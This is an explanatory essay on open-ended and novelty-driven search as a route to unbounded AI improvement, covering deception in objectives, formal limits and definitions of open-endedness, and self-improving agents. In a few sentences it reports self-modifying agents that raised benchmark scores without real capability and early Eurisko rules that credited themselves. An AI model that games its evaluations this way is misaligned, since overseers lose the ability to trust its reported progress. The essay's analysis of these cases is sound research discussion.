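# Open-ended and novelty-driven search as a route to unbounded improvement

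## The claim that search without a goal can improve without end

Open-ended search is the study of computer programs that have no built-in end point. Their designers want them to keep producing things that are new and meaningful to an observer for as long as they run. An ordinary search program works on a set problem, such as finding a fast gait for a walking robot, and stops when it has an answer or gets stuck. An open-ended program has no final answer to find, and may produce pictures, robot controllers, obstacle courses or pieces of software. The subject developed within artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, and for decades few people outside that small field took much notice of it.

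Researchers in artificial intelligence care about search without a goal because biological evolution, which ran for billions of years with no plan, produced the human brain. Some conclude that a program that searches the same way could produce machine intelligence and keep improving it without limit, and that nobody would have to understand how the products work. Others expect such a program to stop producing anything new, or to keep producing novelties that are useless.

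### A loop of three steps

Most of the work builds on evolutionary algorithms, which all run the same loop. The program starts with a batch of candidates, often random ones. It copies them with small random changes, tests each copy, keeps some as parents of the next batch and discards the rest. In neuroevolution, which Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes for lay readers, the candidates are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. The weights begin as random numbers, so the first networks perform badly, but many rounds of mutation and selection produce some good ones. The loop never requires an explanation of why a network works.

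People still have to choose the representation and what the test rewards. The representation is the encoding in which the program writes its candidates, and it determines the search space, the set of candidates that can exist. A program that varies only the weights of a robot's controller, for example, will never give the robot a third leg. The test usually rewards an objective, a fixed measure that the search is meant to increase, such as metres walked. Evolutionary researchers call it a fitness function.

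An objective can misdirect a search. Suppose a government in the 1920s had wanted ovens that cook in a minute, and had paid engineers according to how fast their devices heated food. It would have got better stoves, but a microwave oven needs a magnetron, a tube that drove radar sets. The magnetron's use in cooking became clear only in 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, according to FoAM's reading notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. The magnetron was a stepping stone that was necessary for the microwave oven but had no value when judged by cooking speed. This problem, in which steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution, is called deception. Magnetrons were available to Spencer because engineers were already using them for radar. Many evolutionary programs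 similarly keep earlier candidates available in an archive, which the search can compare against or branch from.

### Why ambitious goals mislead

Stanley and Lehman based a general argument on deception. Lehman and Stanley (2011) wrote in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". A fitness score only estimates a candidate's distance from the goal, and the estimate gets worse as the goal gets more remote. If two-legged robots that cannot yet walk are scored on distance covered, the best early candidates may be the ones that fall the furthest, and falling forward is poor preparation for walking. With more remote goals, the score may give no signal at all. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero.

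Their evidence for search without a goal is that the most inventive processes known have no overall goal. Evolution is not heading for any particular organism. If its goal were reproduction, most of what people admire in evolution would be a step backwards, because large animals reproduce more slowly than single cells. Mathematics, art and technology advance through many people with conflicting aims, who are not all working towards one final theory or machine. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking whichever variant they liked, Stanley bred a sports car from an alien face whose eyes had drifted down until they looked like wheels. Visitors who set out to breed one particular thing were often frustrated.

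Lehman and Stanley also argue that pursuing a single fixed goal eventually stops innovation. If the goal is deceptive, the search gets stuck, and if it isn't, the search ends when it reaches the goal. This explains well why goal-directed search ends, at least for goals that a search can reach, but it leaves open whether a search without a goal would continue. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that their own algorithm, novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones, "pales in comparison" with natural evolution. Six years later, in *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) conceded that even evolutionary algorithms aimed at creative divergence "run out of steam pretty fast".

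The argument also applies only to ambitious goals. According to the extracts that FoAM collected, objectives still make sense when the goal is one stepping stone away. An opponent could therefore propose dividing a remote goal into a series of near ones. Lehman and Stanley answer that for really ambitious goals, it may be impossible to specify the series in advance. That seems right about microwave ovens, but whether it is right about artificial intelligence depends on how many of the intermediate steps engineers can already identify.

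### From inventive programs to machine intelligence

Stanley and colleagues gave a reason to hope that intelligence might come this way. The brain has trillions of connections, but the process that produced it may be far simpler to describe, and so easier to program. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned this hope into a research programme. According to Clune, most of the field follows a manual path, in which researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume, without saying so, that somebody will later work out how to combine them. The paper's deliberately partial list of these blocks runs to dozens. An AI-generating algorithm would learn both the blocks and how to combine them. It needs three parts: a search for network architectures, a search for the learning rules themselves, and a generator of the environments in which the learners train.

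One argument for the programme is historical. Engineers spent years hand-crafting detectors for edges and textures so that computers could recognise objects, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features from data outperformed those detectors. Clune expected learned designs to replace hand-crafted ones in learning algorithms too. He thought it more likely than not that this approach would produce general AI first, though he said he was highly uncertain.

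The environment generator matters most to whether improvement can continue without end. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have become very strong at Go and the video game Dota, but no amount of Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry, because the opponents improve while the environment stays the same. Clune therefore wanted the environments to change too, but deciding what to reward the generator for raised the problem of the objective again, this time at the level of the generator. Rewarding it for producing more intelligent learners would require a measure of intelligence, and Clune expected any such measure to be deceptive.

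Clune argued that open-ended search might be the quickest road. A group at Google DeepMind went further and called it unavoidable. The reasoning of Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, runs roughly as follows:

- A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
- Human beings and their societies gain new knowledge by open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them across the board must be capable of it too.
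- Training on a fixed body of data is unlikely to give a system this ability. Once an observer has learned the patterns in the data, a model of those data has no endless supply of surprises left for that observer. (Their formal definition of open-endedness asks for output that keeps surprising an observer who is nevertheless learning from it.)
- A superhuman system will therefore have to make and test its own conjectures against some source of evidence, and choose what to learn from next.

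The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Hughes and colleagues hedge. They allow that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, and claim only that anyone is unlikely to collect it efficiently beforehand, since written records seldom show how discoveries came about. They also grant that the data are not strictly fixed, because developers periodically retrain models on new data, including some from the models' own conversations. Their conclusion that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness does not guarantee that an open-ended system will become superhuman at anything much. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can only play Go, but it counts as open-ended on their definition because it kept finding winning play that was new to human experts.

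### The complexity brake and the evolution reply

A much older worry is that intelligence is too complicated for anyone to build on purpose. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which ever smarter machines outrun all human ability. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster hardware would not be enough, because somebody must also write the software, which requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They said a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more elaborate their theories become. The brain is especially hard to understand because evolution has shaped each circuit individually, whereas a computer chip repeats one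 kind of transistor billions of times. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the brake also applied to cancer and macroeconomics.

The argument is weak as a forecast. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays it out premise by premise and points out that even if progress is slow and there is far to go, it doesn't follow that the goal won't be reached by a given date.

The more serious problem is the premise that builders must understand what they build. Darwinian evolution produced brains without any understanding of them, and Clune, who calls it a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", treats it as an existence proof. The learned vision systems are a smaller example, since their engineers understood the training procedure but did not have to design or understand the features it produced. Clune accordingly expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce a machine whose inner workings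 nobody understands.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the existence proof from evolution formally and found two weaknesses in it. The first is a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, anyone asking the question would live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than it seems. They think this objection can be wholly or partly answered, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The second is the amount of computation needed to repeat the process. They assumed that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any one time, counting insects and all other animals, and calculated that simulating a billion years of this nervous tissue in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The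 fastest supercomputer of the day reached 10^16. An engineer could skip much of this computation, since evolution was not selecting for intelligence in particular and much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems. The reduction might be 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and they could find no good basis for an estimate.

So the reply refutes the claim that understanding is strictly necessary, but it replaces understanding with an unknown amount of computation and a world rich enough to evolve in. The proponents also do not accept that understanding is dispensable once the system is running. Hughes and colleagues argue that if people can no longer make sense of what a system produces, they cannot oversee it, and it is no longer open-ended for them because they have stopped learning from it.

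### Continuing, growing and accelerating

Sceptics give three reasons to doubt that search without a goal can improve without end. First, a program's representation fixes the space it can search, so it may eventually run out of worthwhile things to find. Second, a program could keep producing new things forever without any of them being able to do a harder task. Third, past systems have levelled off.

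Proponents concede much of the last point. Hughes and colleagues say that the novelty of AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, began to plateau after about a month, and they blame the limits of the task space and of the agent's network. They would like richer worlds and larger agents, though a sceptic would expect those to plateau too, only later.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that a search continues, that capability grows, and that the growth speeds up. A search continues if new kinds of things keep appearing, even useless ones. Capability grows only if the products can handle a wider range of tasks, or harder ones. Growth that never ends can still be bounded. A system that gained 10 points on some scale in its first round, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, would improve forever but never gain 20 points in total.

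Acceleration requires a further assumption about how hard each improvement is to find. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a better one still, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes this from a "speed explosion" and notes that either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, and each doubling of speed takes two years of work as the machines experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. This result assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work. If each required twice as much work as the one before, every doubling would take two calendar years, and speed would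 grow exponentially without an explosion. A complexity brake that affected machines as well as people would slow growth in a similar way, or by more.

The three claims still appear together. Sakana AI, announcing a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026, began with evolution, which "innovates endlessly", and went on to systems that improve themselves and a path to "exponentially improving AI". One result it cites is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and more than doubled its score on a software-engineering benchmark. This is evidence of growing capability on a test that people chose, but a before-and-after score cannot show whether the gains were coming faster or slower by the end. The failures in the company's own work include self-modifications that raised benchmark scores without improving capability, and then failed in deployment.

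## Why a fixed space of possible designs limits what search can find

If a search program writes each candidate as a string of fixed length N bits, it can find at most 2^N candidates, so it must eventually run out of new ones. How much this limit matters depends on how soon the search would reach it.

A 300-bit genome holds about as much data as 38 characters of text, but it can take about 2 × 10^90 forms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had tested a billion billion candidates a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^35, enough to try every form of a genome of at most 118 bits.

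The same count limits how long a closed computer can run without repeating itself. In a deterministic program with no input, each memory state determines the next, so the program loops once any state recurs. With N bits of memory, this must happen within 2^N steps. For a single kilobyte, that limit is more than 10^2,400 steps, which is more than any experiment could ever run.

Systems can get stuck long before they run out of states. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) simulated networks of 100 on-off switches, in which each switch's next position depends on a few others. These networks have about 10^30 states, and each run lasted a million steps. The ordinary deterministic networks still did badly on a measure that gives no credit for staying in one repeating cycle, because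 a deterministic run eventually enters one cycle and never leaves it.

Building complicated things also uses up material. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) considered systems with levels, such as molecules, cells and animals. If m units make up one unit at the next level, something k levels up contains m^k basic units. With m = 1,000, a memory of 10^12 cells has room for a thousand things at the third level but only one at the fourth. Selection also works poorly in small populations, where chance has more effect, so the highest levels would change mostly by drift. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which would continue forever, from effective open-endedness, which produces enough novelty for the purpose at hand. Effective open-endedness is enough for a self-improving machine.

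### From longer limbs to flight

A space can be too large to exhaust and still contain nothing but minor variations. Banzhaf and colleagues sorted novelties by how much an observer would have to change in describing the system. The observer's "model" lists the kinds of things in the system and their variables. A "meta-model" is the stock of general concepts from which such models are made. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), kept this scheme, renamed the levels, and illustrated them with simulated creatures that evolve ways to move:

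- A creature grows limbs of a length not seen before. The observer changes a number and nothing else. Banzhaf and colleagues call this variation, and Taylor calls it exploratory novelty.
- Creatures that had only slithered evolve a legged gait. The observer has to add a gait to the model, but already had the concept of moving forward on land. This is innovation, or expansive novelty.
- A creature flies, where all earlier ones stayed on the ground. The observer needs a new concept. This is emergence, or transformational novelty.

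The two schemes differ on whether endless variation is open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues don't count it, since a car goes through many events without changing the kinds of parts it has. Taylor does, because even a finite space may have more good designs than evolution could visit in the lifetime of the universe. The schemes also treat repeated innovations differently. Once one creature has flown, Banzhaf and colleagues add flight to the meta-model, so a second flying lineage does not count as emergence. Taylor compares every novelty with the observer's original description, and would count the second lineage as transformational too, because it also opens up new possibilities.

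On either scheme, the level assigned to a discovery depends on the observer. A designer who had put flight on the list at the start would not call the first flying creature transformational. Calling a system's discovery transformational is therefore partly a claim about what its designers had not thought of.

Taylor argues that a fixed genome does not always confine a search to small novelties, because the result also depends on the process that turns the genome into a working body. Suppose a creature's genome is twenty numbers that set the size and shape of its limbs. Mutations can flatten the limbs, which is an exploratory change. If the simulator models air, a flat limb that beats fast enough will lift the creature off the ground, and the same twenty numbers now produce flight. If the simulator has no air, no creature can fly, however long its genome is. Taylor calls a route like this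 from one domain of behaviour to another a "transdomain bridge". The limit on what a search can find therefore depends on the building blocks and laws of the simulated world as well as on the genome. Similarly, a search over short scripts can reach much further if the scripts can call a compiler or run an experiment.

Stepney and Beslon (2016), in *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts*, are more doubtful about fixed programs. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Observers see moving patterns called gliders, which are emergent by the definition above. But the code contains only cells, so it cannot use gliders directly, and Stepney and Beslon conclude that such a program probably cannot keep producing new levels. They suggest that the simulator would have to recognise each new kind of thing and write new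 code for it, but they leave open how it could do this.

This seems too strong. The laws of physics contain no term for a cell or an animal, yet animals eat one another. A glider can collide with another glider and change it even if the code never mentions gliders. Stepney and Beslon do establish that a program that must compute every animal from its atoms will need too much computation to make much progress.

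### Theorems about unbounded evolution

Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that researchers largely agree on what open-ended evolution looks like but agree less on what produces it. Some researchers have tried to prove what produces it.

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, looked for a way around the repetition limit. They split a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the rule the organism follows. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states or its rules continue without repeating for longer than those of an isolated system of the same size could. It shows innovation if no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. A system must show both to count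 as open-ended.

An isolated organism with six states must start repeating within six steps. If an environment switches it between two rules, it can go through states 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2 before it enters the loop 5, 6, 4, 1. State 6 leads first to 6 and later to 4, which no fixed rule allows, and the loop starts only at the seventh step. This run counts as open-ended even though it ends in a loop.

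It follows that an isolated deterministic system can never be open-ended, but this is close to being true by definition. The experiment tells us more. Adams and colleagues used rows of three to seven on-off cells, where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, and the researchers compared three ways of changing the rule during a run:

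- When the environment alone chose the rule, 42% of sampled runs were open-ended with three cells, but only 0.7% with seven, and none with eight or more.
- When the rule changed at random, the share fell from 7% with three cells to less than 0.001% with seven.
- When the rule depended on both the organism and an environment of equal size, the share was low but did not steadily decline, and it was 1.1% with seven cells. An environment two and a half times as wide raised that to 5.3%.

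So the mechanism that held up best as the organism grew responded to both its own state and a large outside world. López-Díaz and colleagues found a compatible result in their much bigger networks, where more structured kinds of rule change worked better than constant random mutation of the rules, which did badly.

But "unbounded" has a weak meaning here. With seven cells, it means lasting more than 128 steps. The organism and its environment together form a finite deterministic system with about four million states (seven cells each, plus eight bits for the organism's current rule), so the combined system must repeat within about four million steps. The definition also does not require any of the patterns to be useful.

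In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil removed the repetition limit by assuming infinitely many possible states. Their definition of an open-ended system requires complexity to keep growing without large falls, and they use measures that give low values to random strings. They first tried a weaker definition, which required only that a more complex state always lies ahead. But a program that lists every string of 0s and 1s in order meets that definition on many measures of complexity.

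They proved that any system that is open-ended in this stronger sense must be undecidable, which means roughly that no general procedure can find the complex states in advance. They also give an example of such a system, first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, so the theorem allows open-ended computation but rules out reliably forecasting its growth. Undecidability is necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, since many undecidable programs do nothing of interest.

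Their paper also gives a simple bound on how much information a deterministic system can add over time. The information in a string here is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Anyone who knows the system's rule and starting state can compute its state at step t, so that state contains no more information than the rule, the starting state and the number t, plus a constant. Writing down t takes only about log₂ t bits, so a trillion steps can add only about 40 bits and a small overhead. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar argument in their largely philosophical paper *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* to conclude that a fixed architecture cannot generate irreducible new information by itself.

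This does not limit capability. Perfect play at Go contains almost no information beyond the rules, because a short program could find it by trying every continuation, although nobody could run that program to the end. A beginner lacks only the computation needed to find perfect play, and a closed system can do that computation itself for as long as its hardware lasts.

### Does a general programming language remove the limit?

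Many self-improving agents rewrite code, which suggests an objection to the argument above. Languages such as Python are Turing-complete, which means that with unlimited time and memory they can express anything that any computer can compute. A search space of Python programs therefore already contains every program, including the best possible AI program. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) make a related proposal in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*. They hypothesise that a small set of basic operations, plus rules for combining them, generates an unbounded space of algorithms and behaviours, so recombination could be enough for open-ended intelligence.

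A search finds only what it can reach in the number of trials it can run, even though the reply is right about what code can express. Suppose a language has 50 symbols and a search tries every string in order of length. A trillion trials cover all programs of up to seven characters, and a million times as many extend that only to ten.

In practice, a language model proposes edits that mostly run and make sense, so the search can find programs thousands of lines long. But the search depends on which edits the model tends to propose and on how the encoding translates small edits into changes in behaviour. Momennejad and Raileanu accept a version of this point. They measure progress by whether a system acquires a smaller and more reusable set of operations. That measure would be pointless if it were enough for the space to contain every program.

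*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) calls the difficulty of inventing such building blocks the "vocabulary gap". It gives two conditions for a new building block, or primitive, to be worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within its budget, and let L′(f) be the length of the shortest such solution after the primitive π is added.

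- *Amortised compression:* L(π) + ΣL′(f) < ΣL(f). The cost of defining the primitive, plus the solutions written with it, comes to less than the solutions written without it.
- *Feasibility extension:* some tasks that the search could not solve within its budget become solvable.

For example, suppose a toy robot has ten instructions: go forward, turn right by 90 degrees, and eight others that are useless here, such as flashing a light. It has no instruction for turning left, so a left turn takes three right turns. The search can try two million programs, which is enough to cover all programs with up to six instructions (1,111,110 programs) but not all those with seven.

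Task A is to move one square north and then one square west, starting out facing north. It takes five instructions, because turning left requires three right turns. Task B, two squares north and one west, takes six. Defining "turn left" as a new primitive takes three instructions, but it shortens task A to three instructions and task B to four. The total for both tasks, including the definition, falls from 11 to 10. With task A alone, the total would rise from five to six.

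Task C is to go north, then west, then south. This takes nine instructions without "turn left", which is far beyond the budget, but only five with it. Adding "turn left" brings the vocabulary to 11 instructions, so there are more programs to search at every length, but a budget of two million still covers all 1,948,716 programs of up to six instructions. A useless primitive would have enlarged the search just as much without any benefit.

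Read literally, the compression formula is flawed because Cao and Yang give unsolvable tasks an infinite length. If the family includes task C, the "before" total is infinite, and any primitive that makes every task solvable passes automatically. The condition makes more sense for tasks that were already solvable, so the totals above leave out task C.

The robot's old language could already express everything that "turn left" let it do. The Turing-completeness reply is therefore true but mostly irrelevant. The example also counts against a strict reading of the vocabulary gap, because a system can change its effective vocabulary just by saving useful pieces of its own code. DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Cao and Yang discuss, solves tasks, turns recurring fragments of code into library functions, and uses them on later tasks. Cao and Yang regard it as a bounded exception, since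 people supply its formal language, its range of tasks and its test of success. They assert that no current system could invent the concept of number without training on mathematics, but they report no experiment on that.

### The verifier gap

A search that can invent primitives still has to decide which ones to keep. If the robot had been given only task A, the compression test would have discarded "turn left", and the robot would have remained unable to solve task C. This is the same problem of deception, except that it affects the choice of primitives rather than the choice of solutions.

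Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging new primitives the "verifier gap" and describe a mild form and a severe one. In the mild form, success is clearly defined, but testing for it is slow or expensive, as when a drug needs years of trials. A system can use quicker or less expensive estimates in the meantime, as long as somebody corrects them when real results come in. Otherwise the search may produce results that satisfy only the estimate, as some of the self-crediting rules in the early program Eurisko did.

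In the severe form of the problem, the current evaluator cannot measure a new concept's value at all, because the tasks that would show it do not exist yet. Much of the value of entropy, for example, came from later theories and experiments that nobody could have stated without the concept, not from raising a score that physicists already had. Cao and Yang conclude that an open-ended system would have to extend its own standards as it extends its vocabulary. They place program-evolving systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve well below that level, because people fix the representation and the test in advance, and this human formulation of the problem largely determines how far the system can improve.

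The gap is real, but it doesn't cleanly separate machines from people, because human scientists cannot see the future value of a concept either. Cao and Yang say that scientists still make progress because many people follow their curiosity in different directions and the community later discovers which ideas were fruitful. A large population of AI agents could in principle do the same if something preserved their unpromising ideas for long enough. An archive could do this, but keeping everything would bury the useful ideas, and any rule for pruning would reintroduce an evaluator.

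### What rewriting the improver cannot change

Some researchers think deeper self-modification is the way past a fixed design space. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) call for algorithms that change the rules by which their own rules change, which they expect would allow transformational novelty. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves one limit on what such changes can do, however deep they go.

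Suppose an agent can consult an outside resource A, such as a database or a teacher. Let C(A) be the class of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A can answer correctly on every input. The agent may rewrite its solver, evaluator and improver as often as it likes. If it computes every rewrite using nothing from outside except A, the whole process can decide only tasks that were already in C(A).

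A single fixed program with access to A can simulate the agent one step at a time, treating the agent's improver as data like everything else. The agent's entire history of self-revision is then one run of that program, so the agent can decide only what a program with access to A can decide. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use A, the problem of determining, for every such program, whether it will ever stop.

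With another outside resource, E, the limit becomes whatever is computable from A and E together. This class is larger only if E supplies answers that no program could compute from A. A fixed set of training data never does, because a programmer could copy it into the code. Calls to an ordinary language model running on a digital computer don't either, because another program could reproduce the model's outputs.

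In practice this rules out very little. C(A) ignores time and memory, so even with no outside resource it contains every computable yes-or-no task. A simple calculator program with unlimited memory and a vastly superhuman AI could both remain in this class forever. In Lu's example, an agent stores the answers to more and more inputs of some slow computation. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, but the class never changes. Lu states that the theory sets no limit on the rate of practical improvement.

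Lu also measured some improvement within a fixed class. Agents learned rules by asking a teacher questions, and then the mix of inputs changed. Averaged over the learning period, an agent that revised its own way of choosing questions could guarantee its answers on about 50% of inputs, compared with 9% for an agent whose method was frozen. Self-revision therefore helped, but a simple greedy method written in advance reached 53% with much less computation.

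A limit on information matters more in practice. If two situations look identical to an agent but require different answers, no amount of self-revision will guarantee the right one. For example, if a person has privately chosen a goal and there is no other evidence of it, the agent can only guess until someone tells it the goal. An agent may also need the result of an experiment that it cannot work out from its stored data.

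Tests can leave a similar ambiguity. Lu describes two rules for labelling whole numbers by their last three binary digits. Under one rule, the label is 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. Under the other, the label is the third digit from the end. The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but disagree on 1, so an agent could pass all three tests with the wrong rule. If the possible rules are known to have this simple form, the labels of 1, 2 and 4 determine all the others. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce such a set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two programs to tell apart.

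## Why endless novelty need not bring growing capability

A search that never runs out of new candidates may still never get better at anything. A program that counts upwards from 1 prints a new number at every step and, with enough memory, could continue forever, but after a billion numbers it can still only count. A screen that turns each of a million pixels black or white at random will almost certainly never show the same picture twice, but its later pictures are no better than its earlier ones.

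### Rivals that go round in circles

Competition doesn't guarantee growing capability, even when each new winner beats the last. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which each new version trains to beat the version before it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that each game in a large class of two-player games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the margin of victory is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses average out to zero over all opponents.

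For example, suppose players A, B and C have ratings of 1, −1 and 0, and the cyclic part is worth two points in each match:

| Match | Margin from ratings | Margin from the cycle | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +2 | +2 | A wins by 4 |
| B against C | −1 | +2 | B wins by 1 |
| C against A | −1 | +2 | C wins by 1 |

A is the best player on average and B is the worst. Self-play starting from B moves to A, then to C, then back to B.

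Balduzzi and colleagues therefore try to improve a whole population of players instead of finding a single best one. Their measure of diversity does not count new ways of losing. In Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces between battlefields, training against a weighted mixture of the population did much better than plain self-play.

### What "novel and learnable" leaves out

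Hughes and colleagues try to exclude empty novelty by requiring that an observer can learn from it. In their definition, a system produces a series of outputs, and an observer who has seen the first t of them predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error in that prediction, on a measure that the observer fixes in advance. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss, taken over anything random in the outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

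- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at any point, a still less predictable output would always lie ahead.
- *Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes a given later output easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a research student. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers in a field helps with the later ones.

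A television showing pure static fails the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns how often each shade appears, but every frame comes from the same distribution, so a distant frame is as hard to predict as the next one. If somebody keeps switching the television to a different, arbitrarily chosen distribution, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier distributions give no information about the next one, so the learnability condition fails. The counting program and the rock-paper-scissors players fail the novelty condition once the observer has spotted the pattern and can predict everything.

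A system can still meet both conditions without gaining any ability. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once a day and publishes the complete list of results so far. Its abilities never change. After t days, even a perfect observer knows only the first t results, and will get half of the others wrong on average. The expected number of errors in predicting list T is therefore (T − t)/2, which rises with T and falls as t rises, so both conditions always hold. Hughes and colleagues also offer a version based on how many bits the observer needs to describe each output. List T needs T − t bits, so the machine meets the conditions in that version too.

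The learnability condition requires the observer's predictions to improve, but it doesn't require the system to improve. Hughes and colleagues could exclude the coin-tossing machine on the grounds that the observer's choice of loss determines what is interesting, and nobody cares about coin tosses. But that reply works only because the observer has already decided what matters. A program that proved ever more intricate theorems in an obscure branch of algebra might satisfy an interested mathematician forever and still be useless for anything else. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that open-ended systems could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

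Capability can also grow without novelty. An observer who already knew perfect play at Go would never find the game-playing program AlphaZero novel, however much stronger it became. The two conditions also don't require a system to explore its whole domain. Researchers used adversarial search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, some simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### A definition tied to performance

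Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make a similar objection: an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. Their own definition covers a simple kind of problem called a bandit, after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses an action A, and its reward depends on unknown facts about the environment, written θ. For any level of reward ρ, they define the bit-equivalent:

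B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the agent's choice depends on the facts. B_ρ is therefore the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T. The list of coin tosses contributes nothing under this definition unless knowing the results earns a reward.

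Most standard bandits are not open-ended in this sense. Naming the best of eight slot machines takes three bits, so no agent can use more than that, however precisely it learns a machine's payout. An infinite supply of unrelated machines raises this limit only slowly. After T plays the agent has tried at most T machines, and naming the best of those takes at most log₂ T bits, or about 10 bits after a thousand plays and 20 after a million.

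Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that qualifies. It has an endless row of switches, and each switch that the agent turns on adds its own fixed amount to the reward. These amounts average −1 and only about one in six is positive, so the agent has to find out which switches to use. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. Widening the range on a suitable schedule lets an agent keep improving forever, but the designers have to supply the schedule.

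They also have to supply the reward. The definition excludes useless novelty by bringing back a fixed measure of success, which many proponents of open-ended search wanted to avoid.

### Improvements that never stop

Even on this stricter definition, the score may hardly rise. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a version of the switch problem remains open-ended when the reward is a probability of success, which cannot exceed 1. An agent's success rate could rise by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, without ever reaching 1.

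Whether this counts as levelling off depends on how capability is measured. If a job has many steps and a single failure ruins it, an agent that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. An agent that fails on 0.1% has an even chance of completing about 693. The success rate per step has risen by less than one percentage point, but the agent can do jobs ten times as long. A benchmark score that approaches its maximum is therefore weak evidence that capability has stopped growing.

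Improvement can also continue forever while becoming extremely slow. Suppose a search generates unrelated random candidates and keeps the best so far. Each of the first n candidates is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that candidate n sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, or about 14 records after a million candidates and 21 after a billion. If the quality of each candidate is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, the search will keep setting records forever, but the best quality after n candidates averages n/(n + 1) and never exceeds 1.

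No finite run can reliably distinguish growth that has a limit from growth that doesn't. Gains of 1/n in round n add up without limit, but gains of 1/n^1.01 never total more than 101. Even in round one million, the second gain is only 13% smaller than the first. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the fitness of the bacteria that Richard Lenski began breeding in 1988 will ever level off.

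Records come this slowly because the candidates are unrelated, like the slot machines. If one discovery makes the next easier to find, progress can be much faster and might even accelerate. The stepping-stone argument depends on real search spaces having that structure.

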